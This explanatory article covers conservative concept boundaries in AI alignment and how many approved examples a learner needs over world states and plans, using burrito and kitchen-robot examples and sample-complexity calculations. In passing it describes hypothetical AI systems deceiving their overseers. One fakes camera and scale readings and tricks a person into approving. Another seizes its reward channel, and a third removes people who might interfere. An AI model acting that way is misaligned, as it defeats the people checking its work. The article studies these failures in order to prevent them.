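# How many examples a conservative concept boundary needs over world states and plans

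## Conservative concepts, world states and plans

A conservative concept boundary, also called a data-hugging boundary, is a rule that accepts the approved examples of a concept and as little else as it usefully can. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their operators intend. It is meant as a safeguard for systems that search very hard for ways to satisfy an instruction, because such systems tend to find solutions that fit the wording but that nobody had in mind. Allowing a system to produce only things that closely resemble what people have already approved excludes most of those solutions.

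If each approved example only justifies approving cases very similar to it, the number of examples a conservative concept boundary needs may grow exponentially with the number of variables used to describe a real situation. Whether it does depends on what the boundary has to classify. Situations and plans have logical and causal structure that arbitrary points lack, and this structure may let one example justify approving many cases that are less similar to it.

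### The proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea on a website of explanatory articles, in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, and he starts with numbers. Someone has a numerical concept in mind and answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. At least four rules fit all seven answers:

- all odd numbers;
- all odd numbers between 3 and 19;
- all prime numbers between 3 and 19;
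- only 3, 5, 13 and 19.

The first rule is the simplest, but it also accepts −1 and 9 to the power 999, which have little in common with the approved numbers except that they are odd. The last rule is as narrow as a rule can be, and it is useless for anything new. Yudkowsky wants a rule from the middle of the list, one that is fairly simple and accepts few things compared with other fairly simple rules.

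Yudkowsky's main example is the burrito problem, which is to get a powerful AI to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Suppose the operators show it five burritos and five other objects. A learner that looks for the simplest separating rule has no reason to add "and not poisonous", because it can separate the ten examples without that condition. If the operators add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin and label it bad, the learner may still accept one laced with ricin or radioactive iodine, so the operators would have to think of every poison. Yudkowsky hopes that a conservative rule would spare them this, because the five good burritos happened to contain no poison of any kind, which makes a poisoned one unlike them. The rule must still accept a sixth burrito whose molecules do not match any of the first five.

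*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest concept that separates the two groups may well include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The smallest possible concept contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and since the system cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan, it would have to report that it cannot make a screwdriver. The paper leaves open what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, and even whether the phrase picks out a natural kind. The number of examples needed depends on the answer, because "closely resembles" needs a measure of resemblance, and a different measure gives a different count.

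A heavy penalty for wrong acceptances is not enough to make an ordinary classifier conservative. Readers of the Arbital page suggested this approach, and one wrote down a formula that gives wrong acceptances a hundred times the weight of wrong refusals and adds a term that rewards simplicity. A reply on the same page points out that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the operators don't know about. If no example contains ricin, the learner never makes a mistake about ricin during training, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

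### Why the best-scoring solution is often strange

Conservatism is meant to prevent edge instantiation, in which the highest-scoring solution tends to be an extreme case that the instructor would not recognise as what they meant. The standard example is an AI that learns to bring about smiling faces and fills all available matter with microscopic ones. This results from maximisation rather than from a vague concept and bad luck. More faces fit into the same matter if each is smaller, so maximising their number drives their size to its minimum.

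The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often set the others to extreme values, and that one of those variables may be something people care about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several attributes that people want more of, and a shared resource limit forces trade-offs between them. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on an included attribute and score higher. So when the robot settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

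One example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Human utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero. A robot that maximises only the first two pushes each to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of roughly 14, while an even split gives 5 each, for a total of 20. That loss is tolerable, but the attributes' minimum values may be far lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation can then push utility below any given level, under a condition on how preferences and the resource limit fit together.

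This covers objectives that omit an attribute altogether. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, relay Neth's objection that an objective might include every attribute and merely be simpler than the true one. Their own finite model does not require an omission. People assign each world state a value between 0 and 1, with no state perfect and not all states equal, and an agent passes the test before deployment if it disagrees with them on at most a fraction β of the states. A catastrophic agent, one whose optimisation drives human value to its minimum, can pass exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states, so a single wrong state is enough. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four settings, and the agent can agree with people about three of them while giving the fourth, a crash, the top score. Each further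 switch doubles the number of settings and so halves the smallest β at which a catastrophic agent can pass.

The theorem proves that such an agent can exist. It doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one, and its requirement is weaker if people regard many states as perfect. Still, the theorem is a good reason to distrust average accuracy as a measure for any rule that an optimiser will search, because an error in one state in a billion barely changes the average but matters if the optimiser selects that state.

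Asking an AI for less does not obviously help. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that should produce exactly 15 widgets and scores −(v − 15)² for making v of them. The paper splits the expected score into two penalties, one for the squared distance between the average output and 15, and one for the variance of the output. An ordinary factory can get the average right. The variance comes from accidents and interference, and the AI can push this unmonitored variable to an extreme, close to zero, by building excess capacity, controlling its suppliers and removing people who might get in the way.

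A conservative boundary restricts the options without making the objective any more complete. Variables that the objective omits have to stay near the values they took in approved cases, although a strong enough search may still find unusual options that the boundary allows.

### Causes, not sensor readings

Sensor data is the wrong thing for the boundary to enclose, even though it is what a learning system receives. Two burritos can produce the same image when only one of them contains poison.

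Taylor and colleagues describe a system that learns to put food in a room. A camera and a scale supply the readings, and a person presses a button whenever there is food. The system could print a realistic picture of a sandwich, hold it in front of the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. The readings would then match those of a real sandwich, so a boundary over readings would accept both, however tightly it fit the data and however many examples of real sandwiches it had.

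The boundary therefore has to enclose the causes of the readings, as represented in the system's world model. The agenda suggests treating two states as similar if they lead to similar future observations. For example, moving the camera would reveal that the picture is paper. This fails if the system feeds its own sensors from a simulated world, because no future observation would then reveal the deception. Taylor and colleagues propose also looking at the past leading up to a state, but say this approach needs more work. Sample counts for world states usually rest on the assumption that this problem is solved, so that the learner has the relevant facts and has them right. Without those facts, more examples don't help, since a robot with no variable for poison cannot draw a boundary that excludes it.

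### States, plans and a kitchen

Below, a world state is a list of facts that describes a situation, where each fact is true or false or has a numerical value. For example, a kitchen robot learning which meals are safe to serve might describe a meal with a list that includes these facts: chicken cooked through, yes; chopping board washed since it last held raw meat, yes; dish contains nuts, yes; guest has a nut allergy, no. The list can also include numbers, such as the core temperature of the chicken or the minutes since the rice left the fridge, or use a threshold to turn them into yes/no facts ("the core has reached 75 °C").

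If the robot can see 30 yes/no facts, there are 2³⁰ possible states, a little over a billion. Many never occur. For example, no chicken is both unheated and cooked through. Some facts matter alone, and others only in combination. Nuts, for instance, are fine unless a guest is allergic to them. The head cook knows all this but never writes it down. The robot gets a collection of meals that the cook approved, and no rejected ones.

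Learning from approved examples alone can be a practical necessity, because a representative set of bad examples, such as poisonous meals, may be too dangerous to produce. Leslie Valiant, who founded the mathematical theory of learning in the 1980s, gave a more general reason. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, recall his remark that someone who discusses the attributes of elephants may prefer not to discuss the attributes of non-elephants.

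A plan is a sequence of actions, each of which changes the world state. An action usually changes only a few facts. Cutting raw chicken makes "board clean" false, and washing the board makes it true again. The order of actions matters because slicing the salad before washing the board contaminates the salad, even though the board ends up just as clean as if it had been washed first. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly. With 12 available actions and 8 steps, there are about 430 million, most of them pointless.

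The Arbital page extends conservatism to plans. A system with a conservative plan for making a burrito buys ingredients at a shop and cooks them, even if it could build a machine that assembles burritos from molecules. In another example, an AI in a computer game has watched human players run about and must now move a box across a room. It can fly, but it stays on the ground because the players did. Familiar methods will hopefully bring fewer surprises than new ones, including surprises that no description of the goal would have ruled out.

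### Two errors

A boundary can fail through false acceptance, which lets through something outside the intended concept, as when the robot serves a dangerous meal. It can also fail through false refusal, which rejects an ordinary instance of the concept, as when the robot throws away a good lunch.

It is easy to avoid either error if the other does not count. A learner that memorises the approved meals and refuses everything else never serves a dangerous meal, if the cook's approvals were right. But if ordinary safe meals are spread evenly over a million states and the learner has seen 1,000 of them, it refuses at least 99.9% of the safe meals. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes the same learner judging papayas, half of which are tasty. It makes no mistake on the papayas it has tried but is wrong about half of all papayas, because it rejects every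 new tasty one. A learner that accepts every meal never refuses a safe one, but it will eventually serve one that poisons someone.

Both learners reach their one perfect score without any examples, so a safe boundary needs zero examples until there is a limit on each error. Valiant's 1984 model sets both limits. As Hanneke and colleagues state it, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule that accepts nothing outside the concept and misses at most a fraction ε of the approved distribution. The learner may also query whether particular instances belong to the concept. Apart from those queries, this is very nearly the conservative boundary that the alignment literature took up some three decades later.

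The two limits differ in kind because ordinary meals come up with their usual frequencies, while the robot chooses which of the acceptable meals to make. Refusing a small share of ordinary meals therefore does little harm, but the robot may choose a dangerous state that ordinary cooking would almost never produce.

### Counting examples

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated error with a stated confidence. It depends heavily on the hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules the learner considers possible. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if the class is finite and contains a correct rule, then ln(N/δ)/ε labelled examples suffice, where N is the number of rules, ε is the error and 1 − δ is the confidence. With 5% error and 95% confidence, this is 199 examples for 1,000 rules and 337 for a million. A thousandfold increase in the number of rules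 requires only 138 more examples, so a large hypothesis class does not by itself make the number of examples impractical.

For the many classes that are infinite, the useful measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For example, the robot might consider rules of the form "accept if the fridge temperature lies between a and b". These rules can split 2 °C and 4 °C in all four ways, because some interval contains both, some interval contains neither, and for each temperature some interval contains it alone. They can't split 2 °C, 4 °C and 6 °C in every way, because any interval that contains 2 and 6 also contains 4. The same is true of any three temperatures, so the VC dimension is 2, even though there are infinitely many intervals.

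The VC dimension affects sample complexity because, if a class can split a set in every possible way, the labels on half of the set give no information about the other half. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that, for learners that see both accepted and rejected examples, the number of examples needed is proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

A low VC dimension is not enough to make a class learnable from approved examples alone with no false acceptance. Take the class that contains the rule "every state is safe" and, for each state, the rule "every state is safe except this one". Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule in it rejects two states. An ordinary learner can learn it easily by accepting everything until it sees a rejected example. But Hanneke and colleagues prove that, over infinitely many instances, no learner can learn this class on Valiant's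 terms, even if it can ask questions. The kitchen has a finite number of states, but there are a billion of them, and each approved meal shows that only one is safe.

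## The argument that the number of examples grows exponentially

If approving a meal shows only that that meal is safe, the cook has to approve roughly one meal for each safe state, and each new fact in the description can double the number of meals. This is the core of the pessimistic argument about conservative boundaries, which combines alignment writers' worry that people cannot label enough examples with growth rates from statisticians.

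### Too many dimensions to label

When programmers forbid a bad option that an AI chose because it scored highest on its objective, the AI moves on to the best-scoring option left, which is often very similar to the forbidden one. Alignment researchers call this recurring failure the nearest unblocked strategy. For example, if the objective is human happiness and the programmers rule out giving people heroin, the AI is likely to choose another drug with much the same effect. People do something similar when a new law closes a profitable loophole and they find another scheme that barely complies with it.

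This does not happen in every domain. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, so a programmer who forbids the centre can check that none of the other eight is strategically equivalent to it. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching the definition. The problem arises when a domain is too rich to check and nobody can define the goal exactly. In food safety, for example, the set of molecules that are "not poisonous" is very irregular, even though the phrase sounds like one simple property. Hand-labelled examples will therefore probably fail to constrain every dimension along which the options can vary.

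This argument includes no estimate of the number of dimensions or examples, and it doesn't establish whether the number of examples grows exponentially or only in proportion to the number of dimensions. It is also mainly about examples of what not to do. Its original conclusion was that AIs should work inside conservative categories, which list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden.

Using the exponential argument against conservative boundaries takes another step. Rejected examples would have to cover what Arbital calls "every dimension of potentially fatal variance". Approved examples don't have to, because none of them contains poison, but they must cover the harmless variation, or the boundary will refuse a burrito with an unfamiliar bean or one on a square plate. Five approved burritos, all free of poison and on round plates, give a learner no more reason to treat poison as relevant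 than plate shape. To distinguish the two, it needs many more burritos or some other source of information.

### Counting concepts

Yudkowsky's essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* counts the possible concepts in an example adapted from a textbook by Tom Mitchell. Someone wants to learn which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and air temperature, humidity and wind have two values each, which makes 24 possible kinds of day. Any set of these could be the good ones, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible concepts.

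Learning whether one particular day is good rules out exactly half of the concepts that still fit. After 23 different days, two concepts are left, and they disagree only about the last day. The 23 answers give no reason to prefer one over the other. A learner that treats every concept as possible therefore needs all 24 days as examples.

Forty yes/no attributes give over a trillion possible days and 2 to the power 2⁴⁰ possible concepts. The learner again has to see every possible day, but about 64 examples might be enough if each rule could only require a particular value for an attribute or ignore it.

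The same thing happens in the kitchen example, where the formula ln(N/δ)/ε no longer gives a small number. With 30 yes/no facts and every set of states allowed, the number of rules N is 2 to the power 2³⁰. Taking the natural logarithm removes only one of the two exponentials, so ln N is still about 744 million. For 5% error and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 15 billion labelled meals.

A learner that sees only approved examples is even worse off. The concept might consist of exactly the meals the cook has approved, or of those meals plus any others, so the tightest rule that fits is always the list of approved meals, however long it gets.

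Yudkowsky concludes that nobody learns in this unrestricted way, and that people and machines consider only highly regular concepts. In his words, learning is "nearly all inductive bias", meaning that learners rule out most concepts before they see any data. The essay is better evidence against unrestricted learners than against teaching by example. Yudkowsky also warns that the rules a restricted learner considers may not include the right one. For instance, a rule that can only fix or ignore each attribute cannot express "play when the sky is sunny or the air is warm".

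### Smooth densities

Statisticians also have an argument for exponential growth that doesn't involve counting concepts. One natural way to build a boundary that stays close to the approved examples is to estimate how densely they fill each part of the space, and to accept only the parts where they are dense enough. Estimating a density is impossible without assuming some smoothness or structural condition, as *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) notes.

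A common choice is Hölder smoothness. It requires the density to have a certain number of derivatives, the last of which must not change too abruptly. A number β measures how smooth the density is, and a larger β means a smoother one. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (2024) gives the classical rate, which the statistician Charles Stone established in the early 1980s. With n examples in d dimensions, the error of the best possible estimator on the hardest density of smoothness β shrinks in proportion to

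n^(−β/(2β + d)).

So halving the error means multiplying the number of examples by 2 to the power 2 + d/β. With β = 2, this factor is about 6 in one dimension, 128 in ten, about 131,000 in thirty, and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ in a hundred.

The growth is exponential in d only if β stays fixed. In thirty dimensions with β = 30, halving the error takes only eight times as many examples, but few people would assume that a density over meals has about thirty well-behaved derivatives. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* also cites the practical success of generative models as a sign that the problem may be easier than the rate suggests. The rate describes the hardest density in a large class, and real data may be much more structured.

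Data-hugging with the standard estimator works poorly in high dimensions. The estimator places a small bump on each example and adds the bumps up. *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing* (2024) gives the best bump width as proportional to n^(−1/(2β + d)). With a million examples, β = 2, variables that run from 0 to 1, and the constant factor ignored, the width in one dimension is about 0.06, so the estimate follows the data closely. In thirty dimensions it is about 0.67, or two-thirds of the range of every variable, so a boundary built from these bumps barely follows the data. Halving that width would take 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, times as many examples.

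*Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) shows how fast the number of variables can grow with the number of examples, n, if the error is still to go to zero. The limit is slightly slower than log n, so the number of examples has to grow at least exponentially with the number of variables. According to the same paper, log n is also the limit for estimating distributions over finitely many possibilities, so switching from numbers to yes/no facts doesn't obviously help.

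### Unseen states and nearby states

Smoothness has no direct meaning for a yes/no fact, because nothing lies halfway between "contains nuts" and "does not contain nuts" and the density therefore has no slope there. Many real descriptions mix yes/no facts with continuous variables. For example, the robot may know the chicken's temperature and whether someone washed the board. *Asymptotic analysis of the jittering kernel density estimator* (2017) covers such mixed data and assumes smoothness only for the continuous part. For the yes/no part, the corresponding rate has to come from counting states.

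Suppose approved meals are spread evenly over all 2³⁰ states of 30 facts, and the robot recognises only states it has seen before. The chance that n random meals all miss a particular state is about e^(−n/2³⁰), which is also the expected share of future meals that the robot won't recognise. This share falls to 10% when n reaches 2³⁰ × ln 10, or about 2.5 billion. A cook who approved one meal every second, day and night, would need 78 years to approve that many. With 40 facts, it would take about 80,000 years.

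The figure of 2.5 billion examples depends heavily on the even spread of states. People can visit far fewer states than they could describe, and if ordinary cooking produced just 10,000 states, all equally often, about 23,000 examples would be enough. Those examples are needed only to limit false refusals, because a robot that only repeats approved meals makes no false acceptances.

One improvement is to also accept states that are close to an approved one. With 100 yes/no facts, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, and about 19 trillion of them are within 10 changed facts of a given example. Dividing the first number by the second shows that it would take at least about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ examples to put every state within 10 changes of one. The true minimum may be higher, because the regions around different examples overlap.

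| Changed facts allowed | Least number of examples for 100 facts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 10 | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10⁹ |
| 30 | about 25,000 |
| 40 | 36 |

These figures are for the best possible placement of examples. If the examples are drawn uniformly at random, it takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ of them to bring even 90% of states within 10 changes of an example. Covering only the safe states takes fewer examples, but if one state in a million is safe, the minimum for 10 changes is still 65 billion.

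The table also shows that the number of examples is small when the definition of "close" is loose. Two states picked at random differ in 50 facts on average, so states that differ in 40 are hardly similar. Even with the strictest definition in the table, a rule that accepts whatever is close is not safe. Suppose one of the 100 facts is "contains ricin", and this is false for every approved meal. The rule would accept all 19 trillion states within 10 changes of an approved meal, including about 1.9 trillion that contain ricin.

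If the rule allows even one fact to differ from an approved example, it accepts a meal that is identical to an approved one except that it is poisoned. Allowing no differences would exclude that meal, but the robot would then recognise nothing new. Adding examples doesn't help, because each one brings its own poisoned variants inside the boundary. A rule based on closeness in the raw description therefore gets less safe as it gets more useful.

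### How rare good plans are

The same worry applies to how many plans an AI has to propose before people find one they can approve. Several commenters debated this on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. The debate began with a claim that most plans capable of achieving something very hard, such as curing cancer, involve acquiring power in ways that conflict with human values. If so, a person who reads plans one by one may have to read a huge number of bad ones.

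In *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did not see why it mattered whether 1% of plans are good or 0.00000001%. He argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can build that test into a search. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so the search needs about 7 bits in the first case and 33 in the second, which he did not consider a qualitative difference. He proposed training a neural network to imitate people's judgements and using it to guide the search.

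Oliver Habryka, another commenter, asked where the judgements would come from. He wrote that if people need 10 hours to think through each plan, finding one they approve would take 10⁸ plans and about 100,000 years. His figure is too low for Steinhardt's example, where the share is 0.00000001%, or one plan in 10¹⁰. At that rate, finding one would take about 11 million years.

Steinhardt answered that this count treats all rejected plans as equally uninformative, when people can also rank them. In an experiment where an AI learned to do a backflip, people picked which of two attempts looked more like a backflip, and this feedback helped long before any attempt succeeded. People can also point to the part of a plan that is wrong. Steinhardt thought 33 bits was far too optimistic, though, and gave even odds that the real number is between 1,000 and 100,000. Habryka agreed that rankings help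 but doubted they would supply even 33 bits in a reasonable time if each judgement took 10 hours. He also objected that recognising a solution can be much easier than finding one, as with reversing a hash function, a calculation designed to be easy to do and hard to undo. Steinhardt replied that he meant his claim to cover most problems of the sort that come up in machine learning, not every problem.

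Random sampling is a poor model of a search that learns from its failures, so Steinhardt seems right that the rarity of good plans does not by itself determine how many judgements people have to make. But a commenter called JBlack raised a problem that better search does not remove. Any test for harmful plans will miss some, say one in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for each good one, 10,000 good plans pass the test for each harmful one. If there are 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for each good one, 10⁴⁴ harmful plans pass for each good one.

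Steinhardt replied that people can double-check and combine several sources of information. Nine independent checks, each missing one harmful plan in a million, would be enough even if bad plans outnumbered good ones by 10⁵⁰ to one. JBlack answered that such checks are not independent. If none of the checkers has heard of a particular poison, for example, the ninth check is no more likely to catch it than the first. None of the three had measured what share of plans are good, and the 10⁵⁰ was only an illustration. Still, the exchange shows that the accuracy a boundary needs depends on how many bad plans the search gives it.

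### Four premises

The exponential conclusion depends on four premises:

- Any set of states may be the concept.
- The learner measures similarity in the raw description.
- The boundary has to be right everywhere.
- The examples arrive at random.

The argument depends most on the premise that any set may be the concept. If that premise holds, a million approved meals without ricin are no evidence about whether the concept includes a meal with ricin, because including it fits the data as well as excluding it. A head cook instead has in mind rules about things like raw meat and allergies, which apply to any number of meals at once. A learner that considers only regular rules like these can therefore avoid needing exponentially many examples.

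Measuring similarity in the raw description makes the number of examples depend on which facts the description lists. Adding ten yes/no facts about the crockery turns the 2.5 billion examples into 2.5 trillion, although food safety hasn't changed. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* runs into a related problem, because the space may be too poorly defined to have a size if objects get a separate dimension for every attribute, including correlated ones such as mass, volume and density. The number of listed facts is therefore a bad guide to how difficult a concept is. A better measure of similarity would put ricin far from every approved meal and a square plate close to them, but the learner has to acquire that measure, perhaps from earlier training.

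These two premises are also in some tension. Closeness to an approved meal is informative only if neighbouring states tend to be alike, and they needn't be if any set may be the concept. The pessimist can use the first premise to show that exact learning takes billions of examples, and the second to show that settling for approximate learning doesn't help, but shouldn't add the two difficulties as if one learner faced both.

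To see all 2³⁰ states, the robot needs about 23 billion random meals on average, compared with 2.5 billion to see 90% of them. The premise that the robot must be right about every state is correct for false acceptance but mostly wrong for false refusal, since the robot can cook a good dinner without recognising every safe meal.

While the other premises hold, choosing the examples instead of receiving them at random doesn't greatly reduce the number needed. If the cook could choose which meals to show and never repeated one, covering 90% of the 2³⁰ states would take 966 million examples instead of 2.5 billion. Choosing examples well saves a great deal only when one answer settles many states, which again requires the concept to be regular.

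### Whether the learner needs a separate boundary

In comments on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano (2016), an AI alignment researcher, questioned the need for explicit conservatism. He suggested that the AI should keep a probability distribution over what people might mean by "burrito" and make the thing most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like thing. This would favor an ordinary burrito, which counts under nearly every interpretation, over a strange one that counts under only some.

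Yudkowsky was not convinced that this would give conservative results. Suppose the approved burritos are fresh and the rejected ones stale. The AI might raise the probability by removing all staleness and then continuing in the same direction, past anything people have eaten. He acknowledged that the AI might also consider the hypothesis that a burrito can be too fresh, and that considering enough hypotheses might amount to conservatism. But it might instead learn a model of the people classifying the burritos, and produce a weird object that looks such that they suddenly become certain it is a burrito.

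Three days later, Christiano separated two situations. In one, the operators hope that the AI will generalise "burrito" to new cases in the way they intended. He felt hopeless about that. In the other, a burrito is whatever some judging process would accept, given enough time, and the operators can run this process. They only need the AI not to make mistakes about the process's verdicts. He argued that if the concept "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an AI rewarded for making burritos can already use it to make things that are definitely burritos and collect the reward, so nobody has to build conservatism in separately.

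An AI that makes only definite burritos can ignore the doubtful cases and doesn't need to learn exactly where the boundary lies. This casts doubt on the premise that the boundary must be right everywhere. But this reasoning assumes that there is a safe concept that is easy to learn, which the exponential argument denies. If any set of states could be the correct concept, the AI would be sure only of the burritos that the judge had already accepted.

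Yudkowsky replied by asking Christiano whether they were assuming a judging machine that nobody can tamper with, so that the AI could not seize control of its reward channel. He also asked about poisons that the machine's builders did not know about. If the judge cannot detect ricin, then "definitely accepted by the judge" includes burritos with ricin, and learning that concept perfectly from any number of examples does not help. He thought that generalising conservatively from sample burritos looked much simpler than defining an ideal standard that would cover every poison people could detect with enough computing power.

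Christiano replied that the judge would be hard to build if it had to be extremely powerful. He thought it more likely, though he was not certain, that the judge needs to be only modestly more powerful than the AI that makes the burritos. The operators could run the full evaluation on a random 1% of burritos, so the judge could use 50 times as many resources as the producer while increasing total resource use by only 50%. Even then, he did not think one could simply ask the judge to evaluate the burrito. He expected that some strategy would let the judge win, and called finding it the biggest open problem for his approach.

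## The tightest boundary allowed by a class of rules

The exponential argument requires billions of examples mostly because it assumes that any set of states may be the concept. If the robot instead knows what kind of rule the head cook follows, but not which rule, it can work out which unseen meals must be safe, given the ones already approved, and accept only those. This takes a few hundred examples for some kinds of rule, but still takes billions for others that look equally simple.

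### What the approved examples prove

Without its queries, Valiant's 1984 model describes a learner that fits its boundary closely around its examples and uses nothing else. The learner gets only approved examples, must never accept a meal it should refuse, and may refuse only a small share of ordinary meals.

The learner's best possible strategy here is to consider every rule in its hypothesis class that accepts all the approved examples, and to accept an instance only if all of these rules accept it. The instances it accepts form the closure of the examples.

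If the cook's rule is in the class, the closure contains no false acceptances. The cook's rule accepts everything that the cook approved, so it is one of the rules that fit. Every rule that fits accepts everything in the closure, so the cook's rule does too. This argument doesn't involve probability, so it holds for any number of examples and covers even meals that ordinary cooking would never produce.

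A safe learner can't accept a meal outside the closure, because at least one rule that fits the examples rejects it, and that rule might be the cook's. As Hanneke and colleagues note, a learner that must never falsely accept a meal therefore has to output the closure or part of it. The closure is also the tightest boundary the class allows, because every remaining rule in the class rejects at least one approved example.

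The only errors left are false refusals, and more examples make them rarer. Each new approved meal can eliminate some candidate rules, so the next meal has fewer rules to pass.

### Crossing out conditions

The simplest useful class consists of conjunctions, which are lists of conditions that must all hold. Each condition requires one fact to be true or one fact to be false. The robot can find the closure without listing all the conjunctions. It starts with every possible condition, two for each fact, and crosses out any that an approved meal fails. The remaining conditions form the strictest conjunction that fits the examples, which is the closure. The robot can use the same procedure to learn when an action is safe to take.

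Here it is with six facts and three approved meals:

| Fact | Meal 1 | Meal 2 | Meal 3 | Surviving condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken cooked through | yes | yes | yes | must be yes |
| Board washed since raw meat | yes | yes | yes | must be yes |
| Contains ricin | no | no | no | must be no |
| Plate is round | yes | yes | no | none |
| Contains nuts | no | yes | no | none |
| Guest has a nut allergy | no | no | yes | none |

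The first meal eliminates six of the twelve conditions and leaves a rule that accepts only meals identical to it. The second meal contains nuts, which eliminates "no nuts". The third is on a square plate and for a guest with an allergy, which eliminates two more. The final rule accepts 8 of the 64 possible states, including five the cook has never approved.

The robot at first treats poison and plate shape alike, as in the example of the five burritos. A single approved meal on a square plate removes the plate-shape condition for every meal. The no-ricin condition remains as long as the cook approves nothing with ricin in it, and it excludes every meal containing ricin, even one that otherwise matches an approved meal exactly. A rule based on closeness could not do this without refusing everything new. This is roughly what Yudkowsky hoped a conservative rule would do, although the robot still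 needs a fact for ricin, or for poison in general.

The final rule also accepts a meal with nuts for a guest with a nut allergy. The second meal was acceptable with nuts and the third was acceptable for an allergic guest, and any conjunction that allows each of these must also allow both together. The closure is only safe if the cook's rule is in the class, and this rule isn't, because it allows each but forbids the combination.

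A mistaken approval does similar damage. If the cook once approves a meal prepared on an unwashed board, the robot crosses out the board condition, and no later approval can restore it.

### A few hundred examples for 30 facts

The formula ln(N/δ)/ε, which gave the number of labelled examples for N rules, also works here. Suppose a conjunction refuses more than a fraction ε of ordinary approved meals. The chance that it accepts m random approved meals is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With N conjunctions in the class, the chance that at least one such conjunction accepts all m examples is at most N × e^(−εm), which is no more than δ once m reaches ln(N/δ)/ε. The closure is a conjunction that accepts all the examples, so with probability at least 1 − δ it refuses at most a fraction ε of ordinary approved meals.

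A conjunction over 30 facts can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3³⁰ (about 206 trillion) conjunctions. For 10% error and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 360 approved meals, compared with 2.5 billion for the robot that memorises states.

Irrelevant facts are also much cheaper. Ten extra facts about the crockery add only about 110 examples.

### Conditions that join several facts

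To forbid nuts for allergic guests, the robot needs conditions such as "the dish has no nuts or the guest has no nut allergy". A k-CNF (conjunctive normal form) is a rule made of such conditions, all of which must hold. Each condition may join at most k facts with "or", so conjunctions are the case k = 1.

The robot can again start with every possible condition and cross out those that an approved meal fails. All three meals in the table satisfy the nut allergy condition, so the robot keeps it. The robot also keeps "the plate is round or the dish has no nuts", so it will refuse nuts on a square plate until the cook approves such a meal. After these three meals, a robot that considers conditions on pairs of facts accepts only those three.

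In k-CNF, each condition on k facts forbids exactly one combination of their values, and the closure keeps the condition if no approved meal has that combination. The robot therefore accepts a meal if every combination of k values in it has occurred together in some approved meal. With k = 1, each value must have occurred before, and with k = 2, each pair of values must have occurred together. With k = 30, the whole state must have occurred, so the robot accepts only states it has memorised.

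The number k is the interaction order, the largest number of facts that the robot must consider together. For 30 facts, 10% error and 95% confidence, it has a large effect on the number of examples:

| Interaction order | Possible conditions | Examples needed in a hard case, at least | Examples that always suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 68 | 360 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 12,500 |
| 3 | 34,280 | 9,300 | 238,000 |
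| 4 | 472,760 | 63,000 | 3.3 million |

The last column uses the same formula as before. For order 3, a rule can include or omit each of 34,280 conditions, so there are at most 2^34,280 rules. Many sets of conditions amount to the same rule, so this bound overstates the number of rules and therefore the number of examples needed.

The hard case shows that much of the growth is unavoidable. Suppose every ordinary meal is normal except for exactly three facts, and all 4,060 possible triples are equally common. No two meals then share the same three unusual values, so approving the other meals never proves that a given meal is safe. A safe learner has to see about 90% of the 4,060 meals, which takes around 9,300 random examples.

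A kitchen that serves 100 approved meals a day would collect 360 examples in four days, 12,500 in about four months and 238,000 in six and a half years. Collecting enough for order 4 would take 90 years. However, the number of examples needed does not grow exponentially with the number of facts. Doubling the facts from 30 to 60 multiplies the number of states by a billion, but increases the order 3 figure only about eightfold, from 238,000 to 1.9 million.

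These figures assume that any combination of facts might matter. If a food safety expert could list 200 candidate conditions of any length, and the list included all the true ones, about 1,400 examples would suffice.

Choosing too low an order makes the boundary unsafe, as the nut allergy showed. If the order is too high, the boundary only refuses more meals, because a larger class contains more rules that fit the same examples, and a meal has to pass all of them. A cautious designer who is unsure of the order would therefore guess high and either collect more examples or accept more refused lunches.

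### Which classes are learnable

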